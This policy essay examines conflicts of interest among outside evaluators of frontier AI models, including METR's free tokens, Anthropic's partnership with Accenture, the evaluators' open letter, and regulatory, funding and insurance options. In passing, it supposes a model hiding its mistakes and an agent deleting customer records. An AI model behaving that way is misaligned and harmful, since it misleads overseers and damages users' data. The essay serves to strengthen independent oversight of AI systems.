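A fee is the most obvious tie between an evaluator and a developer. Experiments in other fields suggest that being hired by one side can bias even people who try to be fair. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe several other ties. Many evaluation organisations are small, so one regular client can supply much of their income. Some of their staff come from AI companies and may still own shares, because employees usually have to wait before they can sell. An evaluator may also hope to work for the developer later.

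Owning shares in an AI company can bias an evaluator for or against the company she evaluates. Suppose she owns $2 million of shares in her former employer. If she evaluates that company and her report lowers the share price by 5 percent, publishing it would cost her $100,000. If she evaluates its main competitor instead, a harsh report might raise the value of her shares. Recusing herself from evaluations of her former employer therefore removes only part of the conflict.

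A developer might also buy the evaluator. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire is now one of the four organisations working inside OpenAI. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners want more than money, but OpenAI could make another offer.

An evaluator can have a conflict of interest through its owner. According to Clubic, Anthropic has begun talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia has bought. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If the talks succeed, Hugging Face will evaluate a company in which its owner has a financial interest.

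### METR's free access and computing credits

METR avoids several of these ties. It does not accept compensation for its risk assessments and is funded by donations, but it refuses those made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR recently assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

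METR accepts access to models and free tokens from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers usually measure and charge for a model's use. Some free access is hard to avoid, since only the developer can supply an unreleased model. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew them could damage work unrelated to METR's assessment of that developer.

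Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year and also uses free tokens from developers that would otherwise have cost it $3 million. If the developers stopped supplying the tokens, the evaluator would have to raise another $3 million or cut its work by almost a quarter. To reduce this dependence, it could accept free tokens only for assessing the developer that supplied them, and pay the public price for everything else. A cheaper step would be to publish the value of the tokens it receives from each company.

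METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics still doubt METR's independence, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Clubic adds that METR came out of the AI safety movement, which Anthropic also has links to.

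These ties give METR no obvious financial reason to favour Anthropic, and it has publicly criticised the company's work. But METR may share Anthropic's assumptions about which dangers matter, and a ban on fees would not change that. Adding evaluators from other backgrounds, such as computer security or aviation safety, would probably help more.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture involves both fees and a wider business relationship. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

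Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run, but that the work is too urgent to wait. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may add other evaluators.

The larger conflict comes from Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, to help Accenture's clients adopt AI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants for this work. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

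If Faculty discovered that Claude Code sometimes hides its mistakes and published the finding, Accenture's clients might hesitate to buy the services its consultants sell. Accenture would have this reason to play down the finding even if Anthropic paid it nothing for the evaluation.

There are reasonable arguments for choosing Accenture. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a small research group may lack. Accenture could survive the loss of the contract. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, Anthropic would supply only about 0.3 percent of that revenue. Accenture also has a reason to find faults before its clients do, since they might blame it for recommending a dangerous product.

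These arguments show that Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive, but it still gains when Claude sells well. Hiring by another developer might not avoid the problem for Faculty, because Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI days before its partnership with Anthropic.

American rules for financial auditors would probably prohibit a comparable arrangement. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Securities rules also prohibit most joint business ventures between an auditor and its client. These rules do not apply to evaluators of AI models.

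### The evaluators' open letter

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter saying that embedded evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". As The Straits Times reports, the letter set three minimum conditions for an evaluation organisation:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern it.
- It should not have other significant commercial business with them.
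- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

The letter's conditions would allow a developer to pay an evaluator a flat fee. Anthropic's payments to Accenture could therefore be acceptable, but the two companies' joint business group seems to violate the condition on other commercial business. METR appears to meet all three conditions. Free tokens would violate the last condition if a developer cut them off after a critical report, because the evaluator's reward would then have depended on its findings.

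The criteria for evaluators that Anthropic published in October come closest to an answer. According to Clubic, they require an evaluator to hold no shares in Anthropic and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A large firm can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it, so Accenture could arguably pass Anthropic's test but fail the letter's. The letter's test is better on this point, because an evaluator can have a strong interest in a developer's success without needing that success to survive.

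Reuters reports that OpenAI said in September that AI companies and their assessors should disclose conflicts of interest. This would tell readers about Accenture's consulting work, though disclosure has its usual limits.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code calls for qualified outside evaluators to test models that may pose systemic risks, with some exceptions. The developer chooses these evaluators, but they may not depend on it financially, operationally or through its management. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

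One of the code's exceptions applies when a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and cannot find one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also offer such poor terms that no qualified evaluator accepts them.

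American policy relies more on promises. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. Their promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator is voluntary, so no regulator can penalise a company for choosing a close business partner.

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. An evaluator can turn down work that does not meet these conditions, but cannot make the developer hire an evaluator that follows the standard.

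AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main American proposals for a market of licensed private evaluators, known as independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

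Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a developer defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed this session, although published accounts conflict. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help people identify auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient one.

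In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose tighter rules for this kind of market. They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would standardise the terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, would face a waiting period. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the firms under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation.

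| Rule or proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer | Left open, but the evaluator may not depend financially on the developer | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| White House accord | The developer | Left open | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Typically the developer, from licensed verifiers | Typically the developer | Federal overseers |
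| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five approved verifiers | Typically the developer | The state consumer-protection department |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposal) | The developer, under standard terms | The developer at first, with a search for alternatives | An auditor of auditors |

Under all five, the developer normally chooses its verifier. A licence can exclude incompetent or dishonest verifiers, but the developer may still prefer the least demanding of the rest. The auditor of auditors is modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. Companies under that system also choose and pay their own auditors, but the body can inspect completed audits, which gives auditors some reason to resist their clients.

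### Who should pay?

Developers can pay immediately, and their budgets grow with the industry. It also seems fair for the company that creates a risk to pay for checking it. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that a licensed market would draw engineers, cybersecurity researchers and auditors into the field. Supporters also expect competition among private verifiers to keep standards more current than fixed government rules.

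Like other evaluators whom builders hire, verifiers would compete partly on leniency. Competition would improve their technical work only if something else, such as repeat tests by the licensing body, deterred leniency.

AI companies could pay for evaluations without choosing their evaluators if they contributed to a pooled fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, when they wrote, top companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the evaluators and pay them. The fund would also move evaluators to other companies after a set period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

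This is much better than direct fees, because no company could punish an assessor by hiring someone else. But the proposal relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to bring in the first members and money. If contributions stay voluntary, a company that dislikes the fund's choices can stop paying. Several companies might also agree on an undemanding list of approved methods, since all would benefit from easier tests.

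Anthropic has promised to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie expected from one company. Anthropic could probably afford to pay into an independent fund, but it would have to give up choosing its evaluator.

Philanthropy lets an evaluator refuse developers' money. METR can criticise a company without losing a fee, and donors can support work that no developer would buy. But donations are unpredictable, and much of the money comes from a few sources. Epoch AI, for example, lists a $22.7 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after earlier grants of $8.5 million and $2.7 million. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. An evaluator that relies on one foundation may hesitate to reach a finding that would embarrass its donor,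 as a paid evaluator may with a client.

Evaluators paid by government have the strongest claim to independence when they also have legal powers, because a developer cannot dismiss a public inspector. Governments can leave some of the work to others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares evaluations developed by government staff, contractors working with government, outside groups with grants, and AI companies. It recommends that governments accredit evaluators and help arrange their access to companies. This could bring in specialists who do not want permanent government jobs.

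The usual objection to government evaluation is that officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies do and cannot update rules quickly enough. Hiring experts would help, but AI companies can pay them much more. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may also weaken inspections or cut their funding. Public funding therefore protects evaluators better from developers than from politicians.

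The government could instead collect a levy from developers and pass it to an independent body that assigns evaluators. Developers would still pay but have no power over the evaluator, much like nuclear operators that pay the regulator's fees. If the body also repeated some of the tests, the system would resemble the one that improved pollution audits in Gujarat. This seems the best available combination, but the Gujarat experiment tested simple measurements, so its success may not carry over to judgements about a model's motives.

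### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers argues for compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay when an accident happens, so it has a reason to hire strict evaluators. A developer could still look for an insurer that asked few questions, but that insurer would be risking its own capital, unlike a verifier that only receives a fee.

Steam boiler inspection provides a precedent. Koivula and Tlaie describe an 1865 boiler explosion at a German brewery that a qualified inspector could have prevented. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. The owners all wanted to avoid explosions, and boilers were similar enough for inspectors to learn from one failure how to prevent the next.

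AI accidents could be much larger, and insurers have little experience of them. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's insurance covers only $2 billion. The average yearly cost is

- $100 billion / 1,000 = $100 million for everyone affected
- $2 billion / 1,000 = $2 million for the insurer

An evaluation that cost $5 million and led to repairs that halved the risk would save $50 million a year on average, but only $1 million of that would go to the insurer. The insurer would therefore have little reason to buy the evaluation, even though it would be well worth the money for society. Raising the required cover would strengthen the insurer's incentive, up to the limit of what insurers could pay.

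Insurers would also struggle to set a price. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the settings of the test. An insurer loses money only if the damage leads to a successful claim, so Koivula and Tlaie think insurance would need clear liability laws. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

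Insurance looks most useful for accidents that are fairly common and that insurers can afford to cover, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, because insurers would see enough claims to learn which evaluators were reliable. An evaluator with public or pooled funding would still be necessary for disasters that no insurer could pay for.

### How strict can the rules be when experts are scarce?

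According to the Fortune article, most people who understand the safety of frontier models work for the companies that build them. A rule that excluded everyone with a past or present tie to any developer might leave too few people to do the work. Those who remained might also know too little about how models are trained to recognise a serious problem.

Rules need not exclude this many experts if they distinguish between kinds of tie. Suppose 100 people are qualified. Four developers have each recently employed a different 20 of them, and the other 20 have not recently worked for any of the four. A ban on anyone who recently worked for any of the four would leave 20 people. If each person had to avoid only their own former employer, every developer would have 80 potential evaluators.

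Owning shares justifies a wider restriction, because it can also give an evaluator a reason to be harsh on competitors. If half of the 80 former employees still owned shares and had to stay out of every assessment, 50 people would remain eligible to assess each developer. Some of those excluded could become eligible by selling their shares. Those not allowed to sell could still explain a former employer's systems to the evaluators, as long as they took no part in the judgement.

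Many of the worst conflicts of interest belong to organisations, not individual experts. The open letter's conditions on ownership, other business and contingent payment would bar Accenture from evaluating Anthropic, but Faculty's engineers could do the same work for a firm without those interests. The scarcity of experts is therefore a better argument for short cooling-off periods than for letting a developer's business partner evaluate it.

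Relying on a few trusted organisations also has risks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of bodies control oversight. He is not neutral, because Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, but a small group of evaluators could share blind spots and would be vulnerable if one donor withdrew. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialist firms join forces or subcontract when none has all the skills needed. A biology group and a security group could then evaluate a model together, and neither would have to recruit a complete staff from the developers.
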